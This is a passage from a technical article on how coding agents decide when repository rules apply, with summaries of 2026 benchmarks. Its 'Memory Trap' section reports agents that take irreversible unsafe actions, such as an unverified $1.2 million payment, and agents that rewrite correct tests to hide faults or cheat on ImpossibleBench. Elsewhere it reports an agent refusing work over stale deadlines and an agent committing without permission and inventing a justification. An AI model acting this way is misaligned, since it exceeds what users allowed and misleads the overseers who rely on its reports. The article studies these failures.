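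In the middle layers, the copied state represented whether the condition was true. Copying the state from a run with a false condition into a run with a true one changed the answer almost every time, but copying it from a run with a true condition and a swapped rule almost never did. The results met a criterion fixed in advance in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, scored 0.57 against a required 0.6, but passed at a neighbouring layer. In the English runs of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the state represented the condition's truth up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23.

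The researchers did not find a similarly general mechanism for choosing the action. They trained a procedure to find the part of the state that switches between "dog" and "cat". It worked perfectly on that pair but changed the answer in at most 1.3% of cases when they applied it to "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the same part of the state also switched "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts, so it seems specific to those words.

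If larger models work similarly, an agent could judge a condition correctly and still take the wrong action, and a test that checks only the finished code would not show which step failed. This is still a guess for coding agents. The researchers got the same result when the answers were "block" and "allow", which are closer to real instructions. But they did not test compound conditions or free-form answers, and R2 requires an agent to read a whole change and then write a test.

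### How often agents pick the wrong rules

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in more realistic settings, with 240 cases in six fields, including taxation, the PostgreSQL database and software policy. Each case has original rule documents and a scenario whose facts are spread over several files, and the agent can search the files and run code. In one part of the test, eleven models had to identify the rules needed to answer a question and show how those rules depended on each other. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62.47 out of 100, and the weakest, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 33.35. A model graded the answers, and the scores also cover the links between rules, so they are not percentages of rules found.

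In cybersecurity cases, models found the general requirements but often overlooked controls that applied only under a specific condition. In a game case, they merged separate rules for different travel speeds, each with its own condition.

When the agents also had to answer the question, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 55.29. The researchers found that in 54.9% of its failed runs, the first decisive mistake was choosing a wrong, incomplete or overly broad set of rules despite having the relevant material. But supplying the correct rules raised the scores of the seven models they compared by only 4 to 8 points, so applying the rules was also hard.

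One failure came from a condition that changed partway through. In a game scenario, a magical ward saves a patient from the first blow that would bring them to zero health, then ends. GPT-6.1-Sol recorded that the first blow had used up the ward. Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule but treated the ward as still active and got the later events wrong. An agent that decides once, at the start of a session, whether R1 applies makes the same kind of mistake.

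Average scores also fell as cases involved more rules, from 76.5 with at most three rules to 23.6 with fourteen or more. Rules in an instruction file seldom depend on each other the way tax rules do, so coding agents may well do better than this.

### What to do when the answer is uncertain

Sometimes an agent still can't tell whether a rule applies. It then has to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the rule applies, C_over the cost of acting on it wrongly, and C_miss the cost of wrongly leaving it out. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

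(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

Only the harm caused by mistakes counts here, not the work that a rule does require, since the team accepted that work when it wrote the rule. The harm should include everyone's lost time, because an unnecessary edit may take an agent seconds but take a reviewer ten minutes.

Suppose an agent isn't sure whether a change affects the output of `make gen`. Running the command needlessly takes 1 minute, and leaving outdated code in the repository wastes 60 minutes of a colleague's time. Running it saves time on average if the probability that the change affects the output is above 1 / 61, or about 1.6%, so the agent should run the command unless it is almost certain that the rule doesn't apply.

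The threshold is different for the endpoint at a new address. Suppose an unnecessary integration test takes the team 30 minutes to review and maintain, while a missing one takes 10 minutes to deal with, because a reviewer will notice and ask for it. The threshold for the probability that R2 applies is then 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%, so an agent that thinks R2 is only slightly more likely to apply than not should leave the test out.

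For a prohibition, C_over is the cost of leaving useful work undone, and C_miss is the damage from doing what the team forbade.

The agent can also look for more information before it decides. If looking settles the question at a cost of L, it beats both acting and not acting when

L < (1 − p) × C_over and L < p × C_miss

With `make gen`, at least one of those expected time losses is always below a minute, so the agent should just run the command rather than spend a minute on research. With the integration test, a one-minute search through past changes is worthwhile whenever p is between 10% and about 97%. Asking a developer, which takes 5 minutes, is worthwhile when p is between 50% and about 83%.

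Those figures apply only if a developer is there to answer. If the agent would have to wait until morning, asking about one test is worse than either mistake, so the agent should follow the threshold and mention the doubt in its final message, where the developer can see it and easily change the result. The agent should wait for an answer if both mistakes would be serious, for example when it is unclear whether a rule requires a backup before a slow and irreversible change to a database.

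An agent can only guess at p. This matters little for `make gen`, because any sensible guess is far from the threshold. For the integration test, a guess of 70% is too close to the threshold to rely on, so the agent would do better to look at past changes first.

### Five rules and three tasks

The example repository needs very little of this arithmetic. The table shows whether each rule's condition holds in each task.

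| Rule | Task A: fix a typo in the docs | Task B: rename a field in the schema | Task C: fix a bug in an old module |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: run `make gen` after schema changes | No | Yes, once the agent edits the schema | No, unless the fix reaches `api/schema/` |
| R2: integration test for a new endpoint | No | No, because a field is not an endpoint | No, unless the fix adds an endpoint |
| R3: logging in new code | No | Only if the agent writes new code that outputs a message | Only if the fix adds code that outputs a message |
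| R4: changelog before a release | No | No | No |
| R5: no edits in `generated/` | No | Yes, so the agent changes the folder only through `make gen` | No |

Even Task A could trigger a rule, because the page with the typo might be in `generated/`. R5 would then stop the agent from correcting the page by hand. The misspelt text would come from a description in `api/schema/`, so the agent would correct it there, and R1 would apply too. The agent will notice this when it checks the rules before its first edit, because it sees the file's path.

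In Task B, R4 is the rule most likely to cause trouble. Renaming a field can break other programs, so the change belongs in the changelog eventually, but the request has nothing to do with a release. R4 doesn't forbid an earlier entry. The agent can check whether the changelog has a section for unreleased changes. If other contributors add entries there as they work, the agent should follow that practice. Otherwise, it can describe the rename in the commit message, where whoever prepares the release will find it.

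In Task C, R3 applies only if the fix adds output. If the agent only corrects a comparison, it can leave the surrounding `print` calls alone. If the fix needs a new warning message, the agent writes it with logging.

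## Keeping a rule out of edits it does not cover

An agent can correctly judge that R3 applies in Task C and still apply it too widely, for example by converting forty old `print` calls to logging when only its one new warning has to use it. Agents also over-apply rules when they follow a rule whose condition is false, run checks the task doesn't need, or treat a one-time permission as permanent.

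### Acting when the condition is false

Sometimes the agent understands the rule but has a fact wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a personal repository in which three agent tools worked every day. One of the repository's skills instructs the agent to stop and ask before non-essential tooling work when a deadline is close. In replays of old tasks in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared an old list of deadlines with the computer's current date. The deadlines looked imminent, and the model declined the work in 7 of 30 runs.

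The same repository has a script that blocks dangerous commands by searching for their text. It blocked a harmless documentation edit because the agent's command quoted a forbidden command without running it. A rule can therefore still be applied too broadly after it is moved from prose into a hook, because a text pattern matches a command whether it is mentioned or run.

An unwritten condition can cause the same mistake. The developer blog Rentier Digital describes a harness reminder that was relevant only to malware but did not include that limit. Claude Opus 4.7 applied it to ordinary files and stopped coding. The blog attributes this to the model's more literal reading of instructions. If so, telling the model to follow every rule exactly would not have helped, because the reminder's wording did not limit it to malware.

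*SkillAxe* (2026) describes skills that trigger outside their intended scope as a common cause of worse results. A shared word can mislead the model. For example, "spreadsheet" may appear in both a skill's description of its purpose and its list of excluded cases. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills, and the same kind of failure appeared in 0.8% of cases without them. Some agents applied the guidance mechanically or missed a condition. The 10.0% includes omissions, so the share for over-application alone is lower.

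### New code and old code

R3 applies to "new code", which could mean a new file, function or line. In Task C, counting new lines makes the most sense, because if only new files counted, agents could keep adding `print` calls to old modules.

Even "new line" needs some care, because version control shows an edited line as a deletion and an addition. Suppose the bug in Task C is that the service sends orders nobody has paid for. The fix might look like this:

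```diff
 for order in orders:
-    print("sending", order.id)
-    send(order)
+    if order.paid:
+        print("sending", order.id)
+        send(order)
+    else:
+        logger.warning("unpaid order %s not sent", order.id)
```

The `print` line has a plus sign only because its indentation changed. The message is old, so the agent keeps the call. An agent can check this with `git diff -w`, which ignores changes in spacing. The warning is new and uses logging. If the module has no logger yet, the agent also sets one up, because it can't follow R3 without one.

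The same reasoning applies when an agent moves an old function into a new file. The code is still old, and a reviewer can confirm much more easily that the move changed nothing if the agent didn't also rewrite the function. If the bug is inside a `print` call, such as a wrong order number, the agent corrects the number and keeps the call.

The word "new" suggests that the team accepted a gradual change, even though a module with two ways of reporting messages looks untidy. Converting the forty old calls could also break a script or silence useful messages, in a change whose description mentions only unpaid orders. In Python, `print` writes to standard output, which another program may be reading, while logging by default writes to standard error and drops routine messages.

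Some teams write the limit down, as Codex's developers did in their rule on test modules. A published *CLAUDE.md* has a more general rule that agents should "touch only what you must", match the existing style, and mention unrelated dead code without deleting it. In Task C, "match existing style" would favour another `print`, so a team with both rules should make R3 an exception to the style rule.

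*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt that states the authorised scope no longer tests whether an agent can infer it, because the agent only has to match the text. This is a flaw in a benchmark, but it makes an instruction file easier to follow. If "leave existing `print` calls alone" were added to R3, the agent would not have to infer that limit.

### Unrequested edits that no rule caused

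Developers trace some unrequested edits to instruction files. mcp.directory's *Keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from lying to your agent* relays an r/cursor report of an agent that rebuilt half a module around a deprecated library still listed in its instruction file. But agents also make unrequested edits that no rule prompted, so such an edit is weak evidence that a particular rule caused it.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how often coding agents make unneeded edits. They split 7,660 successful changes by 18 models into blocks, then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation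 13%, and reviewers may welcome many of these additions.

On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Under a stricter check, which also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix, the agents had the higher share of unneeded blocks. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did. To find out whether a rule caused an edit, a developer would have to run the same task with and without the rule.

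### Checks that the task does not need

If an instruction file contains "Before you commit, run the tests", the agent should run them even when it has only fixed Task A's typo. Doing so is not over-application, even if the tests find nothing. The agent over-applies a rule if it runs `make gen` for the typo, or runs the tests again after every sentence it edits.

A small change in wording can limit when a rule applies. Codex's developers once changed their formatting rule from "after making Rust code changes" to "after you have finished making Rust code changes". An agent could read the old wording as a reason to run the formatter after every edit.

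Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied how faithfully agents follow such instructions and what the instructions cost. They ran four models in three harnesses on SWE-bench tasks with model-written instruction files. They also built 138 new tasks from twelve repositories whose developers had written their own files.

The agents followed the instruction files closely. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Agents with an instruction file also ran more tests and read more of the repository. However, the study did not check whether each instruction applied to the task, and the same tendency to follow instructions could also lead agents to apply a rule to edits it does not cover.

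Instruction files raised the cost of a task by over 20% on average. For developer-written files, the increase was at most 19%. The clearest evidence on surplus requirements comes from an experiment in which researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, the average cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench. The success rate did not change significantly on either.

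The paper's conclusion has changed between versions. According to an earlier abstract, instruction files generally reduce success, and unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The latest abstract contains neither statement. The files did not generally improve success. Success fell slightly with model-written files and rose slightly with developers' own, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study therefore supports the view that unnecessary requirements waste money and time, but not that they make agents fail.

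In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the runs with the most redundant verification cost 18 times as much as the median run without any and took three times as long, but were no more successful. Some of that gap may come from difficult tasks that led agents to check more often. OpenAI's code review guidance recommends narrowing or removing rules that repeatedly produce noise, and the same would make sense for checks that keep running on tasks they can't affect.

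### How a one-time permission becomes a standing rule

The most detailed evidence on over-application comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory notes, in which agents record what they learned in an interaction so they can read it in later sessions. The paper distinguishes three scopes.

- The warranted scope, sc(H), contains the situations in which the lesson from H is right.
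- The stated scope, sc(m), contains the situations that the memory's text covers.
- The acted-on scope, sc_π(m), contains the situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

In write-time overgeneralisation, the text covers more than the interaction justified, so

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

An agent acts without warrant in any situation x that is in sc_π(m) but not in sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent has followed an overbroad note. If x is outside sc(m), the agent has applied the note beyond its text, which is read-time overgeneralisation.

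Suppose an agent may act without asking in context c₀ but should check first everywhere else. A full note records the permission with its context, (act, c₀), while a shortened note omits the context, (act, ·). If the agent exactly follows the shortened note instead of the full one, its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the current context x isn't c₀.

R3 can go wrong in the same two ways. If someone shortened it to "use logging, not print", it would also cover the old calls, and an agent that converted them would be following an overbroad rule. If the rule still says "new", an agent that converts the old calls is going beyond the rule.

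Liang and colleagues tested permissions with 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six versions of "just do it, you don't need to confirm with me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a fresh session, the harness loaded either the note, a transcript of the original conversation, or nothing.

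The agent then received one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. In 200 tasks, it could discover a reason to ask the user before acting, and in the other 100, an optional check would reveal the problem. A model rated the stakes out of 10, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions, and an action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running the check.

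Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66–81% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 35–58% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. In one example, a user let the agent delete some benchmark results without checking first. The agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note, it later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without the note.

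A second coding experiment tested a procedure instead of a permission. Over ten sessions, agents repaired outdated tests for code that was correct and read-only, so changing the test was the right fix. They often recorded something like "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then tested 50 cases in which a safeguard was broken and a correct test exposed the fault. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. The table shows how often agents acted unsafely on the 100 coding tasks that required asking the user, and how often they changed a correct test so that it no longer caught the fault.

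| Model | Unsafe action: no memory | Transcript | Note | Fault hidden: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

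A transcript contains the whole original context, so any unsafe action it causes comes from overgeneralisation at read time. Notes usually did more damage than transcripts. On the faulty safeguards, most models did no worse with a transcript than with no memory, which suggests that the context missing from the notes mattered a great deal there. In one case, a broken permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Agents with notes hid the fault in 33 of 60 sessions, and in 30 of those they rewrote the test to assert that an unknown user may delete things.

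The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task's specification and agents are told not to modify the tests. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. One Sonnet 5 agent cited its notes, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory line from a test.

### What carries over to repository files

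*The Memory Trap* tested memory notes, not instruction files, and its percentages do not estimate how often an agent misapplies an AGENTS.md file. The researchers chose every later task to fall outside the memory's warranted scope, and five of the six models came from Anthropic. Developers also write instruction files for permanent use, and colleagues often review them, so a rule is less likely to be a one-time request recorded by accident.

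The mechanism should still carry over, because the notes reached the model as a user message ahead of the task, which is also how Codex delivers AGENTS.md. Unrelated text around a note also did not reliably weaken its effect. Adding a profile of about 1,200 characters on subjects such as gardening changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points.

Rules in instruction files can also begin as corrections in a conversation. Anthropic recommends adding a correction to CLAUDE.md when a developer has to repeat it from the last session. That is sensible for a fact about the build, but a developer who copies "no need to ask" from a conversation into the file widens a permission, as the agents did. The test-repair experiment is probably the closest match to real instruction files, because "when a test disagrees, update the test" could easily appear in an AGENTS.md.

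A one-time permission doesn't belong in an instruction file. A team that wants to grant lasting permission should record which actions it covers. Liang and colleagues suggest that memories include the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and that the harness ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. The check with the user matters because narrow wording was not enough. Memories that a model rated as narrower in scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those rated broadest.

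### When a rule should extend to a similar case

An agent that never went beyond a rule's text would also serve developers poorly, because they often write down the case they have just seen and expect the reader to recognise similar ones. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance that the model "will not silently generalize", and Rentier Digital warns that this breaks prompts that worked only because earlier models silently generalised.

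Suppose the example repository gets a second folder, `clients/`, whose files all begin with a warning that a program generates them. R5 names only `generated/`, but an agent still should not edit `clients/` by hand.

The agent should extend a rule to a new situation only if the rule's reason still holds there, the extension is easy to undo, and the reviewer would expect it in this change.

| Rule and possible extension | Reason holds? | Cheap to undo? | Reviewer expects it? | Decision |
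|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, to a template outside `api/schema/` that `make gen` uses | Yes, the output would go out of date | Yes | Yes | Run `make gen` |
| R2, to new code that receives messages from another program | Yes, other programs depend on it | Yes, by deleting the test | Yes, if similar code has such tests | Add a test |
| R5, to `clients/` | Yes, the next run would overwrite the edit | Yes, nothing has changed | Yes | Change the source instead |
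| R3, to old `print` calls in Task C | Partly | No, the conversions are mixed in with the fix | No | Leave them alone |
| Permission to delete a scratch file unasked, to a customer database | No | No | No | Ask |

The question about the reason is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent can invent a reason that suits what it already wants to do. The other two questions limit the damage from a bad guess. An agent can also check its guess about the reviewer against the project's history. If earlier bug fixes left old `print` calls in place, the next bug fix should too.

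*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses similar criteria to judge whether an agent has overstepped. Its rubric counts refactoring beyond the requested fix as overeager, but allows running tests to verify the work and making a small adjacent fix that the change needs and the agent discloses. Other criteria are whether the action is reversible and whether the agent asked first, disclosed it or kept silent.

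An agent should also disclose when it extends a rule. If it runs `make gen` after a template change, it should explain that R1 doesn't mention templates, so the reviewer can correct the judgement or the rule. It can propose converting the old `print` calls in a separate change, which the team can review without delaying an urgent bug fix.

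## Carrying out a rule every time its condition is met

An agent can avoid over-applying rules by doing very little, but then it fails to follow rules that do apply. In Task B, it might rename the schema field, see the tests pass and commit without running `make gen`, even though R1 was in its context from the start. Perhaps it set R1 aside before the condition became true, or fell back on its default behaviour. Other instructions in its context may have drawn its attention away from R1, or it may have decided that the instruction file had little to do with renaming a field.

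### Rules that go against the model's defaults

A model can comply with a rule by coincidence. If a rule asks for descriptive variable names and the model would have chosen them anyway, its compliance isn't evidence that it used the rule. An against-default rule, which asks for something the model wouldn't do unprompted, is a better test.

*Harness-IF* reports scores for these rules separately. Its researchers, most of them at ByteDance, compiled 642 rules, based partly on instruction files and contributor guides in public repositories. They built 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of requests, and gave the agent 25–35 rules per task through channels such as the system prompt, skill descriptions and project files. Twelve models attempted each task three times, and 256 of the rules received at least one verdict.

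To learn what models do without a given rule, the researchers ran tasks on nine model versions with that rule withheld. The researchers counted a behaviour as the default if at least five of the nine versions showed it. This produced labels for 287 rules, and most of the other labels came from earlier human curation.

Overall, the models followed 72.1–85.9% of the rules that applied. They followed 66.1–78.6% of the against-default rules, and every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these than it did overall. The gap between against-default rules and the rest is larger than this, because against-default rules supplied 52% of the verdicts in the overall score. The average model must have followed about 84% of the remaining rules, compared with 72% of the against-default ones. Against-default rules therefore seem to change what models do most of the time, but less reliably than an overall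 score suggests. In one failure, two agents working on a task that invited explanation wrote an extra documentation file despite an explicit prohibition.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same work, the two models agreed on 62.1% of 116 comparable verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.163. GPT-5.2 may not be far off, since an earlier version of the scoring agreed with human verdicts 69.0% of the time, but no single score is very reliable. The gap is more certain because it also appeared for all twelve models in the 5,013 verdicts that programs reached without a model's help, where it averaged 13.1 points.

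Defaults also change when a vendor updates its product. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the default instruction in Claude Code's system prompt used to be to write no comments. It is now to match the comment density of the surrounding code. A CLAUDE.md rule requiring comments on public functions conflicted with the old default but agrees with the new one in a well-commented project. The rules an agent skips may therefore change after an upgrade.

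### Missing actions and forbidden ones

In most Harness-IF failures, the agent did less than a rule required. The table groups the failures by what the rule required.

| What the rule asks for | Verdicts | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action, or at least a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
| Holding back, or staying under a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
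| A preference or permission | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |

The 77.1% mostly reflects how many rules of this type the agents faced. Rules that demand an action or a minimum accounted for 72.6% of the verdicts, so they would have produced most of the failures even if agents failed every type equally often. The failure rates are a fairer comparison, and they are close, at 23.8% and 20.8%.

The second row counts omissions too, not over-application, because the prohibitions and limits in it were in force.

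A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Rules in settings are often ignored* calls ignored rules a known limitation and warns that models are especially likely to ignore negative rules such as "don't do X". Harness-IF doesn't support the claim about negative rules, since the agents it tested violated prohibitions and upper limits slightly less often than instructions to do something. The claim could still be true of Cursor, which the benchmark did not test.

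Rules with an explicit condition scored 79.7%, compared with 76.0% for plain commands and prohibitions. An "if" or "when" did not seem to make a rule harder to carry out once its condition held, although using a different judge could easily reverse this gap.

### Following every rule in the same task

A developer usually wants an agent to follow all the rules that apply to a change, but an agent can follow most rules on average and still seldom do that. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often agents follow individual rules and how often they follow all of them. People wrote 72 of the benchmark's tasks, and a model expanded the set to 217. The tasks are set in 34 prepared repositories, and agents carry them out in one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo or Droid).

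Each task has an average of 33 yes-or-no checks on both the agent's steps and its result. GPT-5.1 wrote the checks by going through 16 runs of a reference agent for each task and listing every requirement it could find in the instructions. Three models then judged each of the eight tested models, and the results are averages over the three judges.

The models passed 79.8–85.6% of individual checks but passed every check in only 9.7–28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored lowest.

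Some gap is inevitable when a task has so many checks. If a model passed each of 33 independent checks with a probability of 85.6%, it would pass all of them with a probability of

0.856³³ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Opus 4.5 did far better than that, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks. But small failure rates still add up. To get through half of all such tasks without a failure, a model would have to pass about 97.9% of independent checks.

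Besides repository rules, these checks also covered the system prompt, the user's request and the correct use of tools. Only 54% of the tasks had a project instruction file. The share of tasks in which an agent follows every rule in an AGENTS.md is probably higher, because fewer rules apply. In a human audit, more than 95% of the checks were clear and grounded in the instructions. Some of the faulty checks described too loosely when a requirement applied.

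Neither benchmark gives an omission rate for today's models. Harness-IF, dated July 2026, included newer versions of all eight models in OctoBench. Harness-IF's top scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also have successors. Anthropic's autumn 2026 changelog refers to Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the RuleTrek test included GPT-6.1-Sol.

### Conditions that arise late

An agent may read R1 at the start of a session and not edit the schema until an hour later. By then, it has read dozens of files and is concentrating on the code in front of it. A rule such as "Before you commit, run the formatter" applies even later, when the work seems finished. If the rule came from a nested file, compaction may have removed it from the context by then.

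Ding and colleagues found that most models, with the exception of Opus 4.5, were less likely to pass every check in sessions with more turns. They attribute the decline to "context fatigue", but difficult tasks also tend to take more turns, and the study did not give agents the same task in both a short and a long session. The decline is still consistent with agents losing track of rules that they read long before they need them.

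### Too many instructions

Each rule also competes for the model's attention with everything else in its context. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably, but it gives no figures for this effect.

In *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a post for HumanLayer, Kyle (2025) estimates that the best models of the time could follow about 150–200 instructions with reasonable consistency. Kyle argues that as the number grows, models get worse at following all of them, including the ones at the top of the file. Kyle counted about 50 instructions already in Claude Code's system prompt, but acknowledges that the research behind these estimates was not very rigorous. The count is also out of date, because Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable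 loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations may not measure how well the model follows a repository's rules.

The cut also addressed conflicting instructions. Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions and found single requests that contained instructions both to "leave documentation as appropriate" and not to add comments. Claude usually inferred what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

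A built-in instruction can also override a project's rule. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues built 32 tasks that each contained one deliberate contradiction. Where the system prompt contradicted the project's instruction file, the models followed the system prompt in 61–94% of cases. Developers usually cannot see that prompt, so an agent may seem to ignore a rule when it is obeying another one. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice covers one such conflict. Developers can switch off Claude Code's built-in rules for commits and pull requests if their CLAUDE.md has its own.

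### The notice that CLAUDE.md may not be relevant

Claude Code has also given the model a reason to ignore the whole CLAUDE.md file. In November 2025, it sent the file's text with a notice that "this context may or may not be relevant to your tasks" and an instruction not to respond to the text unless it was "highly relevant". Kyle's post describes how to see this by routing a session through a proxy that logs everything Claude Code sends.

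Kyle guesses that Anthropic added the notice because many developers fill the file with fixes for one-off problems, and agents did better when they could ignore them. The post also concludes that a model is more likely to ignore a file when more of it is irrelevant to the task. That is plausible, but the post doesn't compare results with and without the notice. Another message about the file, found in a circulated snapshot of Claude Code's source code, introduces the same text as instructions that override any default behaviour.

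It is unclear whether Claude Code still sends the notice. *Getting Claude to Actually Read Your CLAUDE.md* (Dex, 2026), another HumanLayer post, reports that it was still there in March 2026. A post on the blog BeyondIT, online by May 2026, describes GitHub issue #22309, a complaint about the notice, as still open. Anthropic's documentation from the end of October does not quote such a notice, but explains that CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". A developer can repeat the proxy test to find the current wording.

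An agent should go by each rule's condition, whatever the wording is now. Judging by relevance made the models in Sun and colleagues' study select too many rules, but a threshold of "highly relevant" could make an agent select too few. In Task B, two of the five rules don't apply and a third probably won't, so the file as a whole may look only loosely related to renaming a field, but R1 still applies.

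### Tags that state the condition

Dex kept finding that Claude ignored testing instructions while it was writing tests, and conventions for the service's interface while it was building endpoints. Shortening the file did not solve this. What seemed to help was to put each group of conditional rules between tags that state when they apply. R1 would look like this:

```markdown
<important if="you are changing files in api/schema/">
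- Run `make gen` and commit the output.
</important>
```

Dex recommends leaving general information outside the tags, since it matters to almost every task, and keeping the conditions narrow. A tag for "you are writing code" would match nearly every task, so it would give the model no information.

The post reports "noticeably better adherence" but gives no measurements, and Dex admits having no rigorous explanation. Dex guesses that the tags help because the model no longer has to decide for itself what is relevant. But the tags change several things at once. They add the word "important", put the condition right beside the rules, and mark where the group ends. A plain heading such as "When you change `api/schema/`" might work as well, but nobody can tell without trying both on the same tasks.

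The tags take little effort to add, so a team with a long file could reasonably try them, but a condition that is too narrow can cause new omissions. For example, if `make gen` also uses a template outside `api/schema/`, the tag above gives the agent a reason to skip the command after changing that template.

### Reports from developers

Developers have filed many complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page about ignored rules. In issue #26533, *Opus 4.6 ignores document instructions, repeats failed solutions, and fabricates misleading self-diagnosis*, marlvinvu describes giving Claude a reference document of about 800 lines with a method to follow. The output didn't follow the method, and marlvinvu reports having to ask Claude four or five times to reread the document. Rereading is evidently not enough if the agent doesn't then compare its work with each instruction.

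*LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)* relays another complaint, that Claude Code treated accessibility fixes as optional even though the project's requirements named a minimum standard for accessible web pages. The model was good at spotting accessibility problems when it reviewed code. If that is typical, an agent that reviews its own change against the rules could catch some of what it missed while writing.

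Other issues include the model's own explanation for its failure. *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* cites issue #7777, in which Claude said that its "default mode always wins" because it takes less effort. This explanation fits the results on rules that go against the model's defaults, but it is weak evidence, because a model can give a convincing account of its behaviour without knowing the cause. marlvinvu complains of this in the title of their report, and in issue #34774, Claude committed code without permission and later admitted making up a justification.

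Such reports show what omissions look like in ordinary work, but not how often they happen, because few people file an issue when an agent follows their rules. The reports also go out of date; Opus 4.6, the model in marlvinvu's report, is now several versions old.

### Keeping a list of rules that are due

If an agent keeps a list of rules that might apply later, as suggested earlier for checking conditions, it can use the same list to make sure it carries out those rules. The agent needs to record what each rule requires as well as when it applies.

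1. **At the start,** the agent lists each rule whose condition holds or could come to hold during the task. Beside each rule, it notes what to watch for and what to do. If the harness has a to-do list, the rules belong there, next to the coding steps.
2. **When a condition becomes true,** the agent marks the action as due and decides when to carry it out. It should ask for a required approval before going any further, but a command that rebuilds files can usually wait until the edits are finished.
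3. **Before the commit,** the agent compares the complete change with the list and looks for evidence that it carried out each action, such as a command's output or a file in the change. Its memory of having run a command is not enough, because it may have edited something since.
4. **In the final message,** the agent reports any rule that applied but that it did not carry out, gives the reason, and explains what someone still has to do.

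The agent's report matters because a reviewer reads the lines that changed, and those lines don't show that the agent never ran a command. The agent should mention only the rules that applied, since listing every rule that didn't would make the one that needs attention hard to find.

Ding and colleagues ran the closest test of such a recheck. They took tasks that agents had partly failed in Claude Code, added the failed checks to the request as explicit requirements, and had four models try again. The share of tasks in which a model passed every check rose for all four models. Opus 4.5 gained the least, from 38.4% to 45.6%, and ChatGLM-4.6 gained the most, from 21.4% to 38.2%.

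An agent's own recheck would probably help less, because these agents received a list of exactly what they had got wrong. Some of the gain may also be due to chance, since the paper reports no second attempt without the feedback. Even with the feedback, all four models failed at least one check in more than half of the tasks. If an action must never be missed, a hook is safer than any list the agent keeps.

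### R1 in Task B

Suppose the request in Task B is to rename the field `phone` to `phone_number`. After reading the AGENTS.md, the agent starts with this list:

| Rule | Watch for | What to do | Evidence before the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
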